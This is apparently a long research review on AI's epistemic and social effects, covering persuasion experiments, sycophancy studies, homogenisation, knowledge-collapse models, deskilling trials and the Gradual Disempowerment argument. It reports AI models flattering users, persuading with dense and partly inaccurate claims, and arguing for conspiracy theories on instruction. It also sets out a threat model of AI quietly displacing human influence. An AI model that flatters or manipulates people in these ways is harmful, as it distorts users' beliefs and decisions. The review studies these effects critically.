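Even if a law let each developer define sycophancy, somebody would still have to find out what sycophancy does to people. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on this and on other ways AI could make a society worse at forming accurate beliefs. It describes three: AI can persuade or manipulate people, people can let it think for them, and people and AI systems can keep reusing each other's output until both have a narrower range of ideas to draw on. Yang and colleagues think this narrowing has already begun to make ideas more alike. They also think AI could do more than any earlier tool to improve people's reasoning, but that it won't do so by default.

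Several of the thirty ran leading experiments in the field. Some experiments measure only what a model writes, and most of the others measure what people believe a few minutes after reading it. Very few researchers check months later how much of the effect remains, and anyone worried about gradual manipulation needs to know that.

### Political persuasion

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with one of 19 language models. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rated the statement again. The leading models moved opinion by roughly 9 to 12 points compared with a control group. Among those contacted again a month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

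A ten-point shift is an average movement along a scale. It does not mean that 10% of people changed sides, let alone that they would vote differently.

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Models told to use facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point, so legal rules against profiling would leave most of this persuasive power intact. The instruction to use facts also made the models' claims less accurate. With it, 62% of the claims by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people, because telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

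*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 participants, that compared AI with skilled persuaders, including professional fundraisers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics and had paid time to prepare, but the AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further than they did. Coaching did not close the gap. The AI lost its lead only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, which cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. This fits an expert comment on earlier studies, published by Science Media Centre Spain, that AI systems are not "superhuman persuaders" in a psychological sense and succeed by producing dense streams of information.

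The participants were bad at noticing when that information was wrong. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether they felt that their partner had lied. This is some evidence against Mercier's argument that people are hard to fool. *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (2026) offers an explanation that is still a hypothesis. Listeners can learn something about a person from the effort they put into a fluent, patient answer, but a model can produce such an answer with almost no effort.

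In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted their participants, and 2,782 of them rated the political statements again, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a margin of error from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The earlier follow-up might suggest that an effect loses 60% of its remaining size every month, which would leave almost nothing after ten months. The two follow-ups involved different models and people, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the effect fades quickly and a small part may stay.

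Effects on behaviour have also been large at first. In one of the four experiments, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, the AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, and professional fundraisers raised them by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) extends the evidence to signing petitions, where conversations full of facts were less effective than they are at changing opinions.

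Voters' views of presidential candidates are harder to change than their views on policy, at least in the United States. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Similar chatbots moved opposition voters in Canada and Poland by around 10 points.

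There is much less evidence from real campaigns. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold text conversations with voters. One of their sources, on an election to Wisconsin's Supreme Court, is a case study by a company in this business, which has an interest in showing that the method works. People in experiments are also paid to keep talking, whereas voters can ignore unwanted political messages.

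None of this quite matches the slanted pensions assistant, because nobody told it to persuade anyone. Two older studies come closer. Potter and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Persuaders*, had 935 American voters discuss Joe Biden and Donald Trump with models that had no instructions to take a side. Biden's lead among the participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked people to write about whether social media is good for society, with help from a writing assistant that secretly favoured one answer. The assistant influenced both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. Both studies measured opinions immediately, so neither shows what happens when someone uses a slanted assistant every week for two years. The effects could add up, or people could get used to the slant.

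### Agreement and dependence

The case of the man who fell out with his sister is easier to study, because researchers can vary how much an assistant agrees with the user. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first measured how often 11 models took the user's side. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's users had voted that the writer of each post was in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

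The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with an AI, over eight rounds. Half got a version that tended to agree with them, and half got one that did not. On seven-point scales, those who got the agreeable version rated themselves about one point higher on being in the right than the others did, and half a point lower on willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In a similar experiment with 804 people and invented quarrels, the effects were two to three times as large.

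Participants also thought the agreeable version gave better answers, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. This supports the sixth view's account of how training on approval produces flattery. The effects hardly varied with age, personality or attitudes to AI, which is a problem for laws that protect only vulnerable groups. The agreeable version also mentioned the other person in the quarrel less often, so it may have worked partly by leaving that person out of the conversation.

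Cheng and colleagues measured intentions straight after one conversation and did not check whether the participants later apologised. "Dependence" in their title means a stated willingness to come back, which is very different from the letting agent's condition. They compared two versions of an AI with each other, so the experiments don't show whether the man would have done better by asking a loyal friend.

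*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025) reports similar effects on political opinions in three experiments with 3,285 people. Brief conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain. Participants regarded the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, so people seem to notice bias mainly when it goes against them. If that is typical, it will be hard to apply the Centre for Future Generations' test to flattery, because the test depends on whether a person could in principle notice an influence and contest it.

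One of the longer experiments followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks (Fang and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). Those who used it most reported more loneliness and more emotional dependence on it. But the participants decided how much to use it, so lonely people may have chosen to talk to it more.

*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) defines a belief as offloaded if a person holds it because of what an AI told her, acts or reasons on it, and continues to do so in other situations. In the paper's example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries. It suggests Waitrose, an expensive supermarket, and after months of shopping there the newcomer has taken on a "posh" identity without choosing it. The letting agent's opinion of the bypass would be an offloaded belief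 if it came from the chatbot and she went on to vote based on it. The definition could guide an experiment, but the paper reports no measurements. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), which is mainly about skills, also notes that there is little evidence on how gradual harms develop in individuals.

### Wrong answers and corrected beliefs

*News Integrity in AI Assistants*, which the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published in October 2025, provides evidence that AI assistants misrepresent the news. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Poor sourcing, such as citing an article that did not support the claim, was the most common problem and affected 31% of answers. A fifth of the answers had major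 accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information. Gemini did far worse than the others, with significant problems in 76% of its answers.

"Misrepresented" is a little strong for the 45%, because that figure includes answers with missing sources, which are not necessarily false. The broadcasters also compete with these assistants for audiences, and they did not put the same questions to a search engine or a newspaper for comparison. The answers date from May and June 2025, and developers have since replaced those models. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with significant problems had already fallen from 51% to 37% in about half a year.

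An error rate is also weak evidence of what readers end up believing. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) report randomised trials with 2,858 people. Those who researched political questions with an AI learned as much as those who searched the web. They became more likely to believe true statements and less likely to believe false ones. The assistant's answer to the woman asking about the maternity ward should therefore be compared with the dozen copied articles she would otherwise have read, and it may well be better.

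AI can also correct beliefs that people have held for years. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to talk them out of it. After three rounds, their belief had fallen by about 20% on average, and it was no higher two months later. A professional fact-checker looked at 128 of the model's claims and judged all but one to be true.

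Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, told GPT-4o to argue for a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. It raised their belief about as much as a model arguing against the theory lowered it. Instructing the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced this increase. This is good evidence for the duty of care over facts that Wachter and colleagues propose. It is also good evidence for the sixth view, because a developer can give such an instruction without a law requiring it.

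### Writing and ideas that become more alike

If everyone in a town consults the same assistant, their opinions may converge even if each answer is reasonable. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues call this belief homogenisation in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, and point out that nobody could detect it by inspecting one answer at a time. They think training can cause it, because developers adjust their models towards similar ideas of a good reply. They also describe an opposite danger, that personalised flattery hardens people's existing views. Both could happen at once, for example if the townspeople agreed on what to argue about but held their positions more stubbornly.

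Researchers have measured convergence mostly in writing. In an experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024), 293 people wrote very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers thought the stories written with AI ideas were better, particularly when the author was not very creative, so every writer had a good reason to accept the help. But those stories were also more like one another, which made the collection as a whole duller. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) gave AI writing suggestions to 118 people in India and the United States. The suggestions made Indian participants write more like Americans, the kind of effect that concerns Abiri and Towfigh.

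ChatGPT may make people's ideas more alike even after they stop using it. In *When ChatGPT is Gone*, Liu and colleagues (2024) had 61 students do creative tasks over several days. The students who used ChatGPT lost their advantage in creativity once they had to work without it, but their ideas were still unusually alike a month later. The study is small, and its finding needs to be replicated.

*A Theory of Information, Variation* (2025) describes the evidence of homogenisation as robust and attributes homogenisation to people increasingly treating a model's single, synthesised answer as a main source of truth. That seems fair for stories and essays but is less clear for beliefs, because a person can accept a suggested sentence without changing their mind.

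An earlier fear was that the models themselves would deteriorate. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) showed that if developers train each new model on the previous one's output, rare material disappears first and the text eventually turns into nonsense. They called this model collapse. In later experiments, keeping the original human text in the training data largely prevented it, and developers now deliberately train models on a good deal of machine-written text.

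### How useful advice could reduce common knowledge

Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, shows how AI could reduce shared knowledge without misleading anyone. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) compared it with similar sites in Russia and China, where people had little access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was not yet very useful. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow fell by about 25% relative to those sites. The programmers presumably still got answers, but in conversations that nobody else could read.

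Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, built a mathematical model of where this could lead. The letting agent's work can illustrate it. To settle a dispute over a deposit, she needs general knowledge of the current rules and specific knowledge of what happened in this tenancy. She learns about both by working through the case herself. Other agents benefit when she shares what she learned about the rules, but she gains nothing from sharing it, so she puts in only as much effort as her own cases justify.

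In its simplest version, the model works as follows:

1. The agent chooses an amount of effort, *e*, which costs her *e*^α/α. The number α is greater than 1, so each extra unit of effort costs more than the last.
2. The precision of her specific knowledge is *Y* = *s* + λ*e* + τ. Here *s* is what she knew already, λ is how much she learns from a unit of effort, and τ is the accuracy of the AI's advice about her case.
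3. Her chance of success is *G*(*X*) × *G*(*Y*), where *X* is the community's stock of general knowledge. *G* rises towards 1, but more and more slowly. Because the two terms are multiplied, perfect advice about one tenancy is worthless if nobody understands the rules.
4. If the AI becomes more accurate, *Y* is already high, and her own effort adds less. She therefore makes less effort.
5. The next period's stock, *X*′, follows from 1/*X*′ = 1/(*X* + *kIe*) + Σ². *I* is the number of people who pool what they learn, *k* is how much general knowledge their effort produces, and Σ² is how fast the rules change and make old knowledge obsolete.

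A smaller stock makes effort less worthwhile in the next period, which shrinks the stock further. How far it shrinks depends on how strongly people respond to incentives. The elasticity ε = 1/(α − 1) means that a 1% fall in the reward for effort reduces effort by about ε%. When the stock of general knowledge, *X*, is very small, people's effort is proportional to *X*^(ε/2), while the effort needed to keep the knowledge up to date is proportional to *X*². If ε is above 4, effort shrinks faster than the need for it, and a community that falls below a certain level of knowledge eventually loses all of it. Once the AI passes a critical accuracy, the collapse happens however much the community knew at the start. If ε is below 4, knowledge settles at a positive level, but a more accurate AI still lowers that level.

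An ε of 4 is a very strong response, meaning that halving the reward for learning would reduce effort to about a sixteenth. Some people might react that way to a tedious task they can easily hand over, but a profession with compulsory training seems unlikely to. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that nobody has measured ε, although the prediction of collapse depends on it.

Acemoglu and colleagues find that people's welfare generally rises with the accuracy of AI advice up to a point and then falls. They suggest that a regulator could deliberately make the advice less accurate, after a temporary ban if the stock of knowledge is already too low. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* describes this as politically infeasible, and it would also be technically delicate. In a very large community, the best level of accuracy approaches 1/α of the critical level for collapse.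 Collapse is possible only if α is below 1.25, so the best level would be more than 80% of the critical level. A regulator unable to measure either level would have to aim for one close to collapse.

The basic model also assumes that AI produces no general knowledge. That is no longer true in mathematics, where a computer can check an AI's proof. Acemoglu and colleagues find that if AI does produce general knowledge, the level of knowledge would settle at a low point instead of falling to zero. More accurate AI advice would still reduce that level unless AI could fully replace human learning. AI cannot do this for many local questions, such as what a hospital board decided, because they can't be answered by checking a proof.

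Each generation in the model consists of identical people who make one decision about effort, and the generations never overlap. Robbins argues in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that including older people who pass on what they know would change the model's central results. At the letting agency, an experienced manager might keep explaining the rules to new staff however good the chatbot became. This would help as long as the agency kept such managers and the new staff asked them.

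More encouragingly, better sharing of human knowledge always makes people better off in the model. But *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) finds, in a separate model, that systems trained on local or specialised information improve learning, and that replacing them with a single global system makes people worse informed about at least one thing. The town may therefore do better with a well-run local news service than with a slightly more accurate global assistant.

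### What a court or regulator could use

A product's behavior is the easiest thing for a court to establish. An expert witness could give the man's assistant the 2,000 quarrels used by Cheng and colleagues, or test the pensions assistant for its slant, and report how often each took a side. Such tests are easy to repeat, and their results can be traced to one product. This evidence is most useful where the law does not require an injured person, as in a claim that a developer falsely advertised its chatbot as impartial.

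Evidence about what a product does to people is weaker. The experiments on persuasion and sycophancy randomly assigned people to conditions, so they are good proof that AI can cause these effects, but they report averages. The man could use them to show that agreeable assistants make people about half a point less willing to repair a quarrel, immediately afterwards, but not that he would otherwise have called his sister or that the effect would have lasted until spring.

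Few effects are large, lasting and traceable to a single product. The fall in contributions to Stack Overflow comes close, because comparison with other sites links it to ChatGPT, but nobody has shown how much less programmers know as a result. The reduction in conspiracy beliefs also comes close, but it is a benefit. The lasting effect of political persuasion is small and might be close to zero, and the collapse of general knowledge has been shown only in a mathematical model. So far, there is little evidence of this kind to support Florida's request to make ChatGPT less human-like. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers have not yet established that human-like design causes people to keep handing over their thinking.

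Regulators can do more with this evidence than courts can. Under the Digital Services Act, a company must assess foreseeable risks to civic discourse, and an immediate shift of around ten points in political opinion surely makes a risk foreseeable, even if most of the shift fades. The Commission could also ask for evidence that outside researchers cannot easily produce. Developers already test different versions of a chatbot on their users. A developer could give a random sample of consenting users a less agreeable version for a year, then compare how they and the other consenting users make decisions without the chatbot.

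## What has been measured about the loss of human skills

Deskilling is easier to study than a slow change in beliefs, because researchers can take the AI away and test how well people perform without it. Chalkidis and Søgaard found almost nothing on deskilling at the leading AI conferences, and much of the evidence comes from doctors, economists and education researchers.

### Doctors who had used AI

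Doctors use colonoscopies to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI that marks possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors did without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced such a system. The doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. This is a fall of six percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

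This is only a correlation, because nobody randomly assigned patients to the periods before and after the change. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, lists the season and the mix of patients among the possible explanations. The doctors were also much busier in the second period, when they did 1,382 colonoscopies, including those with AI, so they may have been tired.

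A Norwegian study found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted polyps of at least 5 millimetres instead of adenomas. The six experienced doctors found at least one such polyp in 28.3% of colonoscopies before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped. The margin of error rules out a fall as steep as the Polish one, as far as the two measures are comparable. The seven less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI, then returned to about their starting level without it. Three of those seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so the result is weak evidence about them. This study wasn't randomised either, because every doctor went through the phases in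 the same order.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary, which would reconcile the two findings. The Polish doctors were still using AI on some patients when researchers measured their work on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. It is also possible that the experienced Norwegians had never relied on the AI, since they found no more polyps with it than without it.

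If the loss of skill is temporary, it harms patients more than doctors. A doctor who regains her skill within months has lost little, but a patient whose adenoma she missed on a day without AI may develop cancer.

### People who were still learning

The evidence about learners is stronger because several studies randomly assigned people to use AI. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish secondary school. Some classes practised maths with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version set up as a tutor, and some with only their books and notes. During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and pupils with the tutor scored 127% higher. On a later exam taken without AI, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than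 those who had practised without AI, while pupils who had used the tutor scored about the same as that group.

The tutor ran on the same model as the ordinary chatbot, but its instructions included hints written by teachers and told it not to give away answers. This is good evidence that the ordinary chatbot's design caused the lower scores. But the exam covered what the pupils had just practised, so it shows that they failed to learn some maths in those lessons, not that they became worse at maths in general.

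*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) found something similar among adults. The study asked 52 programmers, most of them fairly junior, to complete two tasks with Trio, a set of programming tools that none of them knew. A random half could use an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. In a quiz immediately afterwards, without AI, this half scored about 50% and the others about 67%. The AI had not made them significantly faster on average, partly because some spent so long writing questions to it. The research came from Anthropic, which sells a coding assistant and had no commercial reason to want this result.

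Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of how each person had worked. Those who let the AI write code and then questioned it until they understood the code scored 86% on average. Those who kept handing errors back to the AI to fix scored 24% and were also the slowest. The participants chose their own way of working, so asking for explanations may not have caused the higher scores. Curious people may ask more questions and also learn more with any tool. Only 26 people were split among six ways of working, so some of these averages come from very few people.

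In the autumn of 2025, at the University of Maryland, researchers randomly chose which of 30 instructors' classes would get an AI study assistant that drew on course materials. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports the results for 2,379 students. In courses that had classes both with and without the assistant, access to it lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. Participation in online coursework fell by 0.90 standard deviations. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to go to university.

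In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, Bartanen (2026) points out that only about 15% of the students with access to the assistant ever used it, and that about 40% of those had only one session. If the whole effect came from that 15%, each of them would have had to fall by about 2.5 standard deviations, enough to take an average student below 99% of the class. Bartanen, an education professor, thinks this alone is enough to dismiss the findings.

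That may be too harsh, because offering the assistant could have changed behaviour in other ways, such as by leading students to think they were allowed to use ChatGPT for everything. But with only 30 instructors, a few strict markers in one group could also produce a large difference. Random assignment makes a study much better at showing cause, but it does not show how an assistant could harm people who never opened it.

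### Lessons in which AI helped

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 pupils in 12 schools in Sierra Leone. In randomly chosen classes, teachers used Gemini in half of their maths lessons for eight weeks. The teacher introduced the topic, pupils worked on it in pairs with the AI, and then the class discussed what they had learned. Maths scores in these classes rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other classes, enough to take a pupil from the middle of the class to the 60th percentile. The margin of error is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49.

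Google was testing its own product, though an outside company wrote and ran the exams. The teachers in the comparison classes had the same training, so training alone cannot explain the gain, but the tablets and the fixed lesson plan might explain some of it. Pupils who were already good at maths gained most, so the lessons may have widened the gap between them and weaker pupils.

A larger American trial also found gains. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, invited instructors to design AI tools for their own courses, then randomly assigned classes to use the tools at once or wait a term. The trial covered 7,200 students, mostly in subjects such as statistics and data analysis. On exams without AI, students who had the tools scored 0.32 standard deviations higher, after adjusting for each class's results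 in earlier years. Attendance and other signs of engagement did not change noticeably.

### What separates the good results from the bad

The clearest difference is whether the AI leaves the learner some of the work. In Sierra Leone, 76% of Gemini's messages asked a question guiding the pupil towards the answer, and only 2% gave a solution directly. In Maryland, the assistant gave direct answers unless an instructor switched it to a tutoring mode, and only two instructors still had that mode on at the end of term. About 74% of the Maryland students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1% asked for comments on their own work.

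These trials differ in too many other ways to prove the point. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, so AI may help more there than at an American university. Li and colleagues attribute their good result to instructors' freedom to design their own tools, but they could not tell which designs worked. The instructors in Maryland also had some freedom but mostly left the settings unchanged. The experiment in Turkey is the best evidence because it compared two versions of one model in the same school.

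*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) found that AI help after a mistake made people more likely to get their next attempt at a maths question right. But the gains on a later test were at best marginally significant, and appeared when the AI was part of a programme that required several correct answers in a row.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website where practice is voluntary, from 2018 to 2025. A style of practice linked to AI was associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those connected to the major international contests. This is a correlation, and weaker programmers may rely on AI more. But the result fits the idea that a test without AI can show whether someone has learned from AI or only used it.

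This is encouraging for the sixth view because a developer can build a tutor that withholds answers, but such a tutor does not help the trainee if her firm wants finished drafts.

### Losing a skill and never having it

The colonoscopy studies compared doctors' performance with their own earlier performance, which is how one would measure the senior partner's loss. What has happened to the trainee can only be measured by comparing learners with other learners, as the trials with pupils and programmers did. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* uses its title as the name for her situation.

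The evidence that AI can keep trainees from developing skills comes from randomised trials and is much stronger than the evidence that experts lose skills to AI, which is one disputed correlation. The partner's complaint is still easier to understand, because she can produce contracts she once drafted herself, while the trainee has to describe a lawyer she might have become. Courts can make that kind of comparison, as the House of Lords did in *Phelps*, but they need some evidence of how the trainee would have developed without the software.

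Evidence of lost skills will become harder to find. The American students in the comparison groups could use ChatGPT at home, so those trials measured the effect of adding one more AI tool, not the effect of AI itself. A lawyer who starts work in 2035 may have no colleagues of her own age who learned to draft unaided, so her skills would seem normal both to her and to an expert witness. Lawyers of her generation could say that older lawyers were better at drafting, but they could not point to a time when they had been better themselves.

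*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a related gap in the data. Companies can observe how people use AI at work on a huge scale, but this mostly reveals what people do with skills they already have. Controlled experiments can measure whether people are acquiring new skills, but only in small groups. It is therefore unknown whether AI is damaging learning across whole professions.

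Giving every generation the same test would help measure a loss of skill. Norway has tested the reasoning of nearly all its young men for military service for decades, and Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018) used the results to show that scores had fallen among men born after the mid-1970s. Younger brothers did worse than older ones, so the decline was not simply due to a change in which families were having children, but the scores did not show what caused it. A similar record of lawyers' unaided drafting would provide a baseline for the trainee's generation, but she would still have to prove that AI caused any decline.

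### Skills that the law protects for other people

The law already requires many people to keep their skills. British doctors must keep their knowledge and skills up to date and renew their right to practise every five years. English solicitors must maintain their competence. Most new solicitors must also pass an exam that includes drafting a legal document without AI, though they don't have to take it again once they pass.

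Aviation does more to preserve human skills because automation has already contributed to fatal accidents. In 2009 an Air France jet lost its speed readings over the Atlantic and the autopilot switched off. The crew lost control, and all 228 people on board died. American airline pilots now have to practise flying by hand in a simulator, including at very low speeds and with unreliable speed readings. The regulator has also urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often on ordinary flights.

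These rules may focus on the wrong part of the skill. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found that their hand-flying had held up fairly well, although they seldom practised it. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. If the same is true of lawyers, the partner may still write good clauses long after she has stopped noticing when one is missing.

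The law here protects passengers' safety rather than the pilots' skill itself. An American private pilot may not carry passengers unless she has made three take-offs and three landings in the previous 90 days, but this rule does not apply when she flies alone. A regulator would have no reason to keep the rule if aircraft became safer without anyone able to fly them. A doctor's duty to stay competent likewise protects patients. If AI became reliable enough never to need a human check, that duty would no longer require her to be able to find an adenoma herself.

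Another weakness of professional duties is that the standard is often based on what other professionals do. Under English negligence law, a doctor is generally not careless if a responsible body of other doctors would have done the same. Courts can reject a practice that has no logical basis, but they seldom do. So if every doctor becomes a little worse at working without AI, the standard can fall too, without any individual doctor having done anything wrong.

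With a fixed minimum standard, a hospital can notice a decline in skill even if every other hospital has the same problem, but few skills have such a standard. For adenoma detection, a European guideline of 2017 sets a minimum rate of 25% for patients aged 50 and over. The Polish doctors' average fell from above that rate to below it.

### Skills with nobody else at risk

Losing the ability to write a letter or reason through a problem unaided does not put passengers at risk, and the evidence about these skills is also weaker. For its claim about critical thinking, Florida relies on an experiment that recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays over four months. *Cognitive Debt*, an anonymous review, reports that participants who had written with ChatGPT showed less brain engagement when they later wrote without it. But only 18 people took part in that last stage. The review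 also cites a survey of 666 people in which those who used AI more tended to think less critically. The survey cannot show whether AI weakened their thinking or people who dislike thinking use AI more.

*Are We Losing Our Minds to AI?* (Pillay, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants analysed documents and wrote an argument. When they had enough time, those who used AI from the start did worse and remembered less, while those who thought first and used AI later engaged more deeply with opposing views. Pillay also quotes the psychologist Sam Gilbert, who accepts that technology changes people's incentives to use an ability but doubts that it destroys the ability. If he is right, the letting agent could recover her judgement if she had to work without the chatbot for a while. The example of the Norwegian doctors mildly supports this view. It is less reassuring for people who never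 learned the skill, because they have nothing to recover.

The law protects such skills in children for their own sake. Nearly every country requires parents to educate their children, even a child who will never endanger anyone by being unable to write, but no comparable duty exists towards adults. A school that lets a chatbot do its pupils' writing is failing at something the state already requires.

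English employment law has occasionally come close to recognizing a legal interest in keeping one's skills. In *William Hill v Tucker* (1998), the Court of Appeal refused to let a bookmaker keep a dealer at home on full pay during his notice period, partly because his skills needed frequent exercise. The partner and the trainee could try to rely on this decision, but the right to be given work depends on the employment contract, and employers now routinely exclude it. The dealer had also been denied all work, whereas the trainee has plenty, but the software does the part that would have taught her something.

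Adults' reasoning affects other people when they vote or sit on a jury, so a government could justify protecting it as it protects pilots' skills. It can ground pilots who are out of practice, but it could not safely bar citizens from voting or jury service for the same reason. Southern US states once made citizens pass literacy tests before they could vote, and used the tests to exclude Black people until Congress acted in 1965. A government can instead teach its citizens and regulate the products they use.

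## Whether a loss of control that people chose step by step is a harm

A lawyer who gives up drafting loses something of her own, even if she never notices. The loss is less definite for the residents of the town with the ranking models. The housing association, the bank and the council each saved money by handing one kind of decision to a model. If the residents end up with little say over their town, it is unclear whether somebody has harmed them or the town has simply changed.

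### Why institutions might stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that many sensible decisions like these could leave humanity permanently without influence, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep these systems in line partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
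3. If AI does the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Some systems already reward things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to others, for example when a company uses its wealth to shape legislation.
6. If all the systems drift together, people may become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and in the worst case unable to feed themselves.

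The argument depends mostly on its second step. About 60% of American national income goes to labour, and workers spend much of it on things they want. Governments need taxpayers, and even dictators need soldiers and police, who can refuse an order. Rulers funded by oil have less reason to bargain with their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar of a state funded by taxes on AI profits.

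The town's council has a small version of this safeguard because it needs planning officers, who live nearby, hear complaints in the supermarket and can refuse to approve something absurd. Nobody designed this as a protection and no statute mentions it, so nobody has to consider it when the council buys an AI model.

Kulveit and colleagues think restraint by one organisation achieves little, because a bank that keeps its loan officers will lose business to cheaper rivals that use AI. A fix can also move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend on the state for money, and the state would no longer need them.

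The evidence from oil is weaker than this account suggests. Haber and Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil and mineral wealth to make them more authoritarian. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Formal rights can evidently protect people whose work nobody needs, but so far they have done so only in societies that needed most people's work.

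### Criticisms and replies

Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as very rough notes, that a few people gaining enormous power is more likely than everyone losing it. If wages disappear, income will go to the owners of capital, who are human. Heads of government and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers where things were heading, and these leaders are few enough to agree to stop. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

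Kulveit replied that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it, so people living off investments would need the state to keep protecting their property. He also doubts that being formally in charge means having power. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the name of His Majesty, who has almost no say in how much it collects or who spends it. An AI system that served a government department faithfully might similarly serve the department's interests over those of any person in it. A co-author added that leaders might knowingly accept a bargain that made them rich for life and left AI in control afterwards, which would pressure their rivals to do the same.

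In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, another co-author, also used the monarchy as an example, asking how kings who once owned everything became figureheads. But English kings did not drift into that role. Parliament executed one and drove out another, and everyone involved knew they were fighting over power.

Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes this kind of conflict central to his criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?* He objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes only feedbacks that make matters worse, although societies also notice what is happening to them, argue about it and organise against it. He thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause an upheaval before the technology arrives, much as a rumour of bankruptcy can ruin a sound bank.

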